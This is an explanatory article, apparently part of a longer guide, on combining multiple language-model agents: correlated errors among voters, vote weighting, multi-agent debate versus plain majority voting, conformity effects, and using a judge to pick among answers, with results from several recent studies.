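A panel of 21 voters at Amazon had hardly more effective votes than Kohli's panel of nine. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, gave seven models three different prompts each. The voters checked whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as "colour: silver", and answered correct, incorrect or unknown for 12,726 products. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. It was 0.34 between voters from different model families and 0.53 between voters from the same family, which were always one model with different prompts.

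This panel beat its best member, by 95.2% to 92.1%, so shared errors don't always cancel the benefit of a vote, and the effective number alone doesn't show whether voting will help. The size of the lead is less certain, because the reference labels depend partly on the panel. For 88.9% of products, the majority matched the data generator's intended label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review. A lone voter that correctly disagreed with such a label was counted as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 3.0%, so the bias could account for part of the three-point lead.

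Unanimous labels looked more reliable in the same audit than in Kohli's data. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels in the sample. It is usually clear whether a product description mentions silver, but often unclear whether one sentence follows from another.

Newer models still share their mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on Kohli's three datasets with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. The panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. The models answered with a single word at temperature 0, so the results don't cover long reasoning or tool use.

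Correlations can be much higher on questions about the future. In *Unanimously Bullish*, a 2026 study of trading signals, the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent voters of the same accuracy would be right 64.9% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. These forecasting errors have a size and a direction, so the 0.77 isn't directly comparable with correlations between right and wrong answers. An unexpected event also raises the correlation by pushing every forecaster's error in the same direction.

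### Choosing the same wrong answer

The effective number records whether two models fail on the same question, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. That matters when there are many options, because scattered wrong votes can still lose to the right answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this second kind of overlap on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

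| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often than other models did. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the overlap among those that remain.

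The random baseline makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is. Test writers include wrong options meant to tempt people, so any group of test-takers would choose some of them more often than others. Faulty answer keys also add to the overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 tested models got wrong, and traced some of the models' agreement to flaws in the test.

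### Weighting the votes

One proposed remedy is to give better agents more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for agents whose errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. With $K$ possible answers, an agent with accuracy $x_i$ should get the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

With two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and an agent that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The stronger agent can outvote two of the weaker ones but not three. If all the agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule is an ordinary majority vote.

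Kohli tested whether weighting the models' votes could make up the shortfall from correlated errors. One method weighted each model by its accuracy on labelled items. Another, Dawid–Skene, used agreement between the models to estimate each one's typical mistakes without labels. A third used the correlations to reduce the weight of models that duplicate one another.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
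|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Dawid–Skene achieved this on AlphaNLI, where it gained 0.8 points. Accuracy weights could do little because the models had similar ability, scoring 64% to 72% on MNLI. Weights based on correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the result 2.5 points worse on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers them unstable.

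Ai and colleagues also use what one agent's answer predicts about the others' answers. The software first collects answers to many unlabelled questions and estimates how likely agent $i$ is to say A when agent $j$ says A, and when agent $j$ says B. It can then estimate each agent's accuracy from these frequencies and put it into the formula above. It can also compare the number of votes for each answer with the number expected from these frequencies.

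That comparison adapts a rule for human crowds called "surprisingly popular", which picks the answer that gets more votes than people predict. The rule can find the right answer even when only a few people know it. Ai and colleagues show that it should do worse than a simple vote when the agents are independent and better than chance. Their reversed version calculates the expected votes from the answers that the other agents did not give. In a simulation with two options and four agents of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy, the original rule scored 79.9%, a simple vote 85.1%, the best agent alone 90.3% and the reversed rule 90.5%.

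On real questions, the gains were smaller. Weighting the votes of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 by their inferred accuracies raised the score on MMLU from 89.3% to 90.4%, still below the best single model's 91.0%. The weights added 1.5 points on a set of preferences between pairs of replies, and 0.5 points on predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health programme. They helped most on MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, raising accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%.

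Delegation uses the agents' reasoning as well as their answers. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most common answer, and kept more of its vote the more its eight samples agreed. The rest went to groups whose reasoning used similar language, which could pass part of it on again, until all of the vote was assigned to answers.

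Delegation scored 42.2% on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, compared with 40.7% for a simple vote among the groups. The whole gain came from the measure of confidence, and choosing which groups received the delegated votes added nothing. The baseline may also explain part of the gain, because a vote among 16 groups treats a divided group like a unanimous one, and Sakai and colleagues scored every tie as wrong. Counting all 128 samples directly would largely avoid both problems.

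### Choosing different voters

Because weighting recovers so little, the choice of voters matters more. Mixing model families, the usual advice, hardly helped in Kohli's panel. Pairs from different families had a mean error correlation of 0.389, only 0.047 below pairs from the same family. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of voters fell to 1.93.

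In the Amazon panel, three model families with one prompt each scored 91.8% on average, against 89.9% for one family with three prompts. This seems to conflict with the other study, but the Amazon test compares different models with repeated use of the same model. Together, the two studies support using several models instead of several prompts, though models from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

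Measured errors are a better guide to which models to combine. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 models on Kohli's three datasets. They did the same with a different group of 32 models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, some other panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate models. Replacing one or two members raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The replacements ranked lower on their own but were less similar to the other members. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same questions.

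Voters can also be chosen by how they reason, which requires no labels from the task itself. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) sorted 25 models into three clusters by how they reasoned on 350 general questions, and took the most typical model from each. These three models, Qwen2.5-72B, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4, were right on 81 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts, against 80 for a vote of all 25. On a second forecasting test they scored 0.302 against 0.296. These differences are too small to show that the three were better, but they suggest that the other 22 added little. Picking the most dissimilar models within each cluster gave no improvement over the full vote on either test. Chetlapalli and colleagues conclude that a panel should represent the main styles of reasoning, without seeking disagreement for its own sake.

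A different kind of evidence can help more than another opinion. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) had seven models vote on whether programs were correct, then replaced one of the votes with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Accuracy rose, although the effective number barely changed (−0.04). Replacing one vote can change the result only when the margin is one vote, as it was for 16.2% of programs. Replacing a majority vote with the test result in those cases raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%.

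The test result alone scored 87.6%, so relying on it was better than giving it one vote among seven. It had an advantage, because a program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests, and such a program also passes any fifth of them. In 370 of the panel's 569 errors, the margin was wider than one vote, so replacing one voter could not correct them. Shu's result also shows a limit of the effective number. It is an average over all questions, so it can miss an improvement on the few where the vote is close.

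### Measuring shared errors on your own task

A developer can measure the overlap with a few hundred labelled questions and a spreadsheet:

1. Collect questions from the real task, in their usual mix of easy and hard, with answers you trust. In Kohli's data, the effective number settled down at about 200 to 300 items.
2. Run every agent separately, with the prompt, temperature and tools it will have in use. Record first-round answers, because discussion creates agreement of its own.
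3. Mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and keep the answers themselves.
4. Calculate the error correlation for every pair. Suppose that on 300 questions agent A is wrong 60 times, agent B 75 times and both together 39 times. Independence would predict 15 shared errors, and the correlation is 0.46.
5. Average the correlations and calculate the effective number of votes.
6. Compare the majority's accuracy with that of the best agent and the average agent. Work out separately how often the majority is right when all the agents agree.
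7. Read the questions that every agent got wrong. Correct any faulty labels and repeat the calculation.

For multiple-choice questions, you can use the same data to estimate what the vote would score if the agents were independent. To do this, you can shuffle each agent's answers separately among the questions that have the same correct option, then retake the vote. This keeps each agent's accuracy and typical mistakes but removes the link between agents. You can then compare the real vote's score with the average over several hundred shuffles.

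Kohli advises caution when the effective number of voters is less than half the actual number. Larger panels reach that threshold at a lower mean correlation, 0.125 for nine voters compared with 0.5 for three. Falling below it is a reason to look for less similar agents or drop redundant ones, but the comparison in step 6 shows more directly whether the vote is worth running.

Accurate agents need a larger sample. Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the MNLI items, so 200 items gave about 65 errors per model. An agent that is right 95% of the time makes only about 15 errors on 300 questions, and two or three shared errors can change the correlation substantially. To see how uncertain the estimate is, one can draw a new sample of the same size from the questions, allowing repeats, and recalculate the effective number. The middle 95% of the results from a thousand such draws gives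 a reasonable range. The correlation is undefined for an agent with no errors, so the sample must include questions that the agent gets wrong.

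## Deciding whether agents should talk before they vote

Discussion lets agents correct one another, but it also makes their votes less independent. In the supplier case, an agent that overlooked the maintenance fee can add it after reading another agent's calculation, but it can just as easily copy a fee that doesn't exist.

### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues compared the vote after a debate with a plain vote on the first-round answers, using five agents and seven benchmarks. The tasks were arithmetic, GSM8K, medicine and formal logic from MMLU, two sets of common-sense questions, and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. All five agents ran the same small model, and the debates lasted two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy, with a range where it depended on the number of rounds:

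| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no debate | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, each agent reads all the others | 70.5–73.8% | 67.6–69.3% |
| Debate, each agent reads only some of the others | 71.6–73.3% | 67.5–69.9% |
| Debate, a central agent rewrites the answer each round | 65.5–66.7% | 56.7–60.9% |
| Plain vote on first-round answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The plain vote had the best average with both models. Debates in which agents read one another directly did best at two rounds and got worse after that. Kaesberg and colleagues also found no benefit from extra rounds. Debates with a central agent scored below a single agent. A mistake in the central agent's rewrite can reach the whole group, and no separate answers remain to outvote it.

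With Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99.0%, while a two-round debate in which every agent read all the others scored 76.0%. On GSM8K, the vote led by the 5 points reported earlier. On the other five benchmarks, the same debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote led by 1.4 points on those five.

The gap was also smaller with stronger models. When three GPT-4 agents took four of the tests, voting and debate scored within 1.6 points of each other on every test. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K, and debate scored 93.7% to 94.0% when every agent read all the others' answers. In these tests, debate barely changed the scores but used more compute.

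### Why debate may leave beliefs unchanged on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of debate. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading a set of answers, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

Suppose each of five identical agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the only wrong one. In the model, an agent's belief in the right answer is its chance of giving that answer, here 60%. All five agents answer, then each reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears. On average three are right, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the belief stays at 60%. If four are right, the belief rises to 70%, and if two are right, it falls to 50%. Averaged over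 all possible results, weighted by their probability, the belief is still 60%.

In general, let $p$ be an agent's belief in the right answer, $w$ its total weight and $n$ the number of answers it reads. Let $\bar p$ be the average belief of the agents that gave those answers. The agent's expected belief after the round is

$$\frac{w\,p + n\,\bar p}{w + n},$$

which equals $p$ whenever $\bar p = p$. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

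The condition $\bar p = p$ holds for identical agents that all read one another. It can fail when agents read only their neighbours, or when some agents are better than others. Suppose two agents each have a total weight of 5, with beliefs of 80% and 40%, and each reads both answers. The stronger agent's expected belief falls to 74.3% and the weaker one's rises to 45.7%. Their average stays at 60%, so the debate doesn't improve their average accuracy.

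The more important assumption is that agents count every answer equally, however good the argument behind it. People expect debate to work because a sound argument should persuade more often than a faulty one, and the model leaves that out. The theorem therefore can't show whether real agents do more than count answers.

Debate can also make the vote less accurate even when the average belief stays the same. In the example with five identical agents, a plain vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, all five agents share the same new belief, which is sometimes 70% and sometimes 50%. If they answer again and vote, the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before on average, but the agents are now more likely to be right or wrong together.

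The model, in which gains and losses cancel, fits only some of the measurements. It fits those on HellaSwag, one of the common-sense sets, where the average accuracy of Qwen agents stayed between 78.7% and 79.0% over five rounds. It can't explain the drops on formal logic and arithmetic. On formal logic, average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, but agents in the debate averaged 54.0% in round 1, which the paper counts as the round after they have read one another's answers. Their average fell to 48.8% in round 2 and then levelled off.

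### How one round removes disagreement

Even when debate leaves accuracy unchanged, it can hide which answers are doubtful. Shu (2026) measured this in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, using seven agents from seven providers, including Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3-max. The agents judged whether each of 600 programs was correct, and the right answers came from running each program's full set of tests. The agents first gave their verdicts separately. Then, in each of three debate rounds, every agent saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again.

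The results below cover the 291 programs on which all seven agents gave a readable verdict in every round:

| Stage | Unanimous | Split 4–3 | Verdicts changed since last stage | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round answers | 39.5% | 10 programs | – | 91.8% |
| After one round of debate | 95.2% | 2 programs | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| After two rounds | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| After three rounds | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

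Almost all the agreement formed in the first round of debate. The majority's accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, or two programs. On a slightly larger set of 323 programs, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority the agent had seen. One agent correctly found a bug but then abandoned its verdict, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

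Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one agent dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and the agents were unanimous on all 22. Shu concludes that debate removes the disagreement that would have warned a user of these errors.

For these 291 programs, a split vote was a weak warning of error even before the debate. Most first-round votes were split, so a split verdict was wrong only slightly more often than a unanimous one (9.1% compared with 7.0%). A 4–3 vote is a better warning. Over all 600 programs, the first-round majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the rest, but no 4–3 votes remained after two rounds of debate.

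Shu also tested one round of debate on 141 competition math problems from MATH-500. The share of problems on which the agents agreed unanimously rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong answers rose from one to seven.

### Rereading, seeing verdicts and seeing reasons

Agents might agree after a debate because good arguments persuaded them. To test this, Shu replaced the debate round with three alternatives, all starting from the same first-round verdicts. In one, each agent took a second careful look without seeing any other agent's answer. In another, it saw the other agents' real verdicts but not their reasons. In the last, it saw random verdicts with stock explanations, such as "appears to have a logical error". The comparison covers 280 programs:

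| What the agent saw before deciding again | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first-round answers) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78.2% |
| Only the program, for a second look | 83.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Simply giving the agents a second look produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity. Showing them the real verdicts added 6.0 points, and showing them the reasons added another 4.3. The 4.3-point gain may not be due to persuasion, because including the reasons also made the prompt longer.

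Agents changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in each of the four conditions. The other agents' verdicts mainly affected the direction of those changes. When the verdicts in the prompt were random, and so carried no information about the program, 89.5% of the changes were still towards the more common one.

### Unreadable replies on disputed questions

Shu's results leave out more than half of the 600 programs, because the software dropped a program as soon as any agent's reply had no readable verdict. The first debate round removed 277 programs. The agents' first-round votes had split 4–3 on 31.1% of these, compared with 3.7% of the programs that stayed. The majority had been right on 70.8% of the removed programs, compared with 92.0% of those that stayed.

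Programs that drop out between rounds can distort a before-and-after comparison. Verdicts were unanimous for 25.0% of all 600 programs in the first round, and for 93.8% of the programs that survived the next round. Comparing these figures overstates the effect of debate by about 13 points, because the survivors were easier to agree on. Shu avoids this by following the same 291 programs throughout.

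One agent, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, but that result covers only 298 programs, so we don't know how debate affects most of the disputed cases. Developers can still treat repeated unreadable replies as an easy-to-detect sign that a question needs an outside check.

### When agents abandon correct answers

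Debate can also make the vote less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Each group voted before and after two rounds of debate, on five samples of 100 questions from each of three datasets. Five of the groups show the range of results:

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
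|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across ten groups and three datasets, debate lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations and raised it in nine. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, but accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell for every group. Six of the nine gains were on GSM8K, where agents can check a calculation step by step.

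Agents changed from a correct answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage agents from agreeing for the sake of agreement with a prompt that promised a payoff for each correct answer, but it didn't significantly reduce these changes.

The study doesn't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five GPT-4o agents on MMLU-Pro. On questions where the agents disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. Even alone, agents changed 37% of their answers. This rate varies widely by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

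In 960 cases, an agent that kept its answer when alone switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 349 cases, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316. Switching helped these agents slightly more often than it hurt them, unlike the agents studied by Wynn and colleagues.

Of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer to adopt, and only 11% faced a majority that had it. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. Agents gave the right answer 14.0% of the time when one peer had it, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Debate therefore does little to spread a right answer that only one agent has.

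It is hard to stop agents from switching to wrong answers without also stopping them from switching to right ones. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were likely to adopt another's answer and told those agents to think independently. This reduced both kinds of switch and didn't measurably improve accuracy.

### Debate against revising alone

Because agents change so many answers when they reread a question, debate should beat a vote taken after each agent has revised its answer alone. In the test by Hao and colleagues, it didn't:

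| Method | Accuracy of the vote on 4,900 questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on first-round answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each agent revises alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after agents see one another's answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after agents see answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

On the disputed questions, individual agents averaged 45.9% accuracy after full debate, compared with 42.2% after revising alone. But the majority vote was no more accurate after debate than after revising alone, because debate corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Debate also used 57% more tokens.

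Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran a similar test with ten identical agents and three small models, on a version of GSM8K with larger numbers and on hard MMLU subjects. They also gave some agents other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to see whether a longer prompt alone made a difference. These are the votes in the third round:

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
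|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Revising alone beat debate in all six rows, although the differences with Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because every agent read nine other replies.

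The most dramatic result, Ministral's 20.7% on GSM-Hard, is probably better explained by truncated replies than by bad advice. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers there after reading the others. But the ten agents wrote 3,384 tokens per problem during debate, or about 338 each, and the limit was 350, so many replies were probably cut off before the final answer. On MMLU-Hard, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, debate lowered Ministral's score by only 3.3 points.

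### Where discussion helps

According to *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate can beat a vote only if the agents propose at least one correct answer and have some way to recognise it, so that the final step selects that answer instead of counting how many agents repeat each proposal.

Choi and colleagues tested how much debate improves when agents are steered towards correct answers. They used the answer key to lock in any agent's answer once it was right, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds of full debate from about 71% to 82.9%. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so they also tried two rules that use the majority answer instead. Under the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the second, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. These scored 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the plain vote's 76.9%.

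Training can make the agents better at judging answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matched how often they were right, and to use the other agents' confidence when revising their answers. They also drop the assumption that every answer counts equally, and prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round if confident answers are more often right and agents give them more weight.

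They also started each debate with more varied answers, by sampling ten and choosing five with as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91%. The full method beat a plain vote on all six benchmarks with both models they tested:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: vote | Qwen2.5-7B: full method | Llama 3.1 8B: vote | Llama 3.1 8B: full method |
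|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag | 76.2% | 78.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| MMLU | 76.4% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| GPQA | 33.5% | 36.1% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.0% | 89.0% | 83.2% | 85.4% |

Discussion alone doesn't account for these gains, because the method used trained models and ten initial answers, while the vote used five answers from untrained models. But a version trained to combine answers without stating confidence did worse in most comparisons, so stating confidence seems to have helped. Zhu and colleagues also found that ordinary debate tends to help more on harder datasets, where the first-round answers vary more. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) takes a related approach, training agents so that their own critique of a debate favours the right answer.

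Agents can also use outside evidence to recognise a correct answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that combine several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

Across their six datasets, groups also moved from a wrong majority to a right final answer in 20.7% of debates, and from a right majority to a wrong answer in 3.6%. Much of that gain came from medical questions, but recoveries outnumbered losses on every dataset except one about ethics. Without a test of agents revising alone, we can't tell how much of the gain came from discussion. But lone dissenters who were correct changed the outcome in only 5.8% of debates and failed to do so in 13.5%.

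*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to predict from three first-round votes which questions would benefit from debate. The votes showed where debate would do no harm, but not where it would help. On average, debate beat voting only slightly, because its many wins and losses mostly cancelled out.

### Recording and checking answers before the debate

A plain vote is the better default when agents have no new evidence to share and no reliable way to check an argument. If you do use debate, it's best to save every first-round answer before any agent sees another's. You can then check whether the agents originally disagreed, and compare the vote before and after the debate on questions whose answers you know.

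Outside checks, such as running a program's tests or looking up the disputed fee in the supplier case, also belong before the debate. Shu tried replacing one agent's vote with the result of a partial test run, as described earlier. Before the debate, this corrected the majority on two of the 291 programs and introduced no errors. After one round of debate, when only two close votes were left, it changed no results.

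Shu also tested a rule that lets the test result decide whenever the vote is close. Applied before the debate, the rule raised accuracy by 0.69 points, again two programs. After the debate, it had no effect because no votes were close. Letting the test result overrule the panel on any program after the debate lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, or one program. These effects are tiny because few close votes remained in the sample, but they show why it matters whether the test result is used before or after the debate.

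A practical sequence is:

1. Collect the first-round answers separately and save them with their reasoning. Keep a record of unreadable replies too.
2. Run any outside check on the split questions, starting with the closest votes. If there is no automatic check, send the most important ones to a person.
3. Hold a debate only on questions that are still open, and give the agents the result of the check. In the study by Hao and colleagues, the agents disagreed on only 21% of questions, so this also saves most of the cost.
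4. Return the first-round split with the final answer, so that a user can see that a unanimous result began as a 4–3 vote.

Even asking agents to reconsider alone should wait until after the check, because in Shu's test reconsidering alone removed most of the disagreement.

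## Letting a judge pick one of the answers

As in the supplier case, a judge can choose a correct minority answer or reject a correct majority answer. Judging is more accurate than voting only if the judge chooses correct minority answers more often than it rejects correct majority answers.

### What the judge reads

A judge needs at least the question and the different answers in the pool. Developers can also give it the agents' reasoning, the log of a debate, the number of votes for each answer, or evidence from outside the pool.

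*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on biomedical questions. The system gives its judge every candidate answer and the retrieved passages. Its developers switched from a majority vote because a judge can reject a claim that the passages don't support, even if several models produce it. They found the judge most effective on yes-or-no questions and on questions that ask for a name or a list, where it could check the answer against the passages.

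Without outside evidence, the judge depends on the agents' own reasoning. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested how much that reasoning helps. They took 713 pools of eight answers in which the right answers were outnumbered, and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rank each pool from best to worst. The table shows how often the judge placed a right answer above a wrong one from the same pool, which would happen 50% of the time by chance:

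| What the judge read | Right answer ranked above a wrong one |
|---|---|
| Answers with their reasoning | 68.4% |
| Reasoning only | 65.5% |
| Answers only | 65.4% |
| Answers, each with another agent's reasoning | 48.2% |

Letting the judge read the reasoning as well as the answers added only three points. When the researchers attached the wrong reasoning to each answer, the judge could still see every answer but ranked them no better than chance, which was worse than when it saw no reasoning at all.

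Vote counts are also informative, but they may bias a judge toward the majority answer. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues gave medical questions to five DeepSeek agents. In one design, the agents discussed their answers, and a judge then read everything they had written. In the other, the judge read a pooled list of evidence that didn't show how many agents had chosen each answer. When the right answer was outnumbered, the first design returned the most popular wrong answer 73% of the time, and the second did so 60% of the time.

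The two designs had nearly the same overall accuracy, 42.2% and 41.9%, compared with 41.1% for a plain vote. Hiding the counts may have led the judge to pick some correct minority answers but reject about as many correct majority answers. The designs also differ in whether the agents talked first, so the counts may not explain the whole difference.

### Scoring, comparing and solving again

The simplest judge scores each answer separately, and the answer with the highest score wins. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that these scores are unreliable because the model has nothing to compare the answer with, so it often gives a plausible wrong answer a high score. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports that, on 500 pairs of solutions, comparing the two solutions was 86% accurate and scoring them separately was 59% accurate. Separate scoring recognised most of the right solutions but also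 accepted many wrong ones.

Comparing every pair soon requires a lot of computation, because 16 answers form 120 pairs. Singh and colleagues use 16 to 48 comparisons instead. Their method first compares each answer a minimum number of times. It then repeatedly pairs answers with similar records, as a Swiss chess tournament does, because those comparisons reveal the most about the ranking.

In each comparison, the model gives both answers a mark from 1 to 10, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. The weight $w_{ij}$ of a comparison is the difference between the two marks divided by 9, the largest difference possible. A small minimum weight ensures that even a tie counts a little. The score of answer $i$ is its weighted share of wins:

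$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},$$

with $v_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose an answer wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 5 to 6. The weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so its score is 0.86, although it won only half its comparisons. On programming and mathematics problems, the tournament improved accuracy by up to 10% over separate marks. The same model wrote and judged the answers in these tests.

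A judge can also solve the problem itself and return the candidate that matches its own answer. The judge then acts as one more agent, with the deciding vote, so this method works only as well as the judge can solve the problem. It also uses more tokens than reading the existing answers.

### How much there is to gain

Any judge that picks one of the agents' answers can be right only when at least one of those answers is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit with three agents on two sets of questions. On MuSiQue, where each question combines several facts, the majority vote was right 29.8% of the time. In 83.1% of its errors, no agent had the right answer. A perfect judge could therefore add 11.9 points and reach 41.7%. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the vote scored 59.9%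 and a perfect judge would score 69.4%.

Ji and colleagues found a similar margin on their medical questions, where always choosing the best first-round answer would have scored 13 to 14 points more than the systems did. Real judges gain only part of this margin because they also choose wrong answers to some questions that the vote gets right.

### When overruling the majority pays

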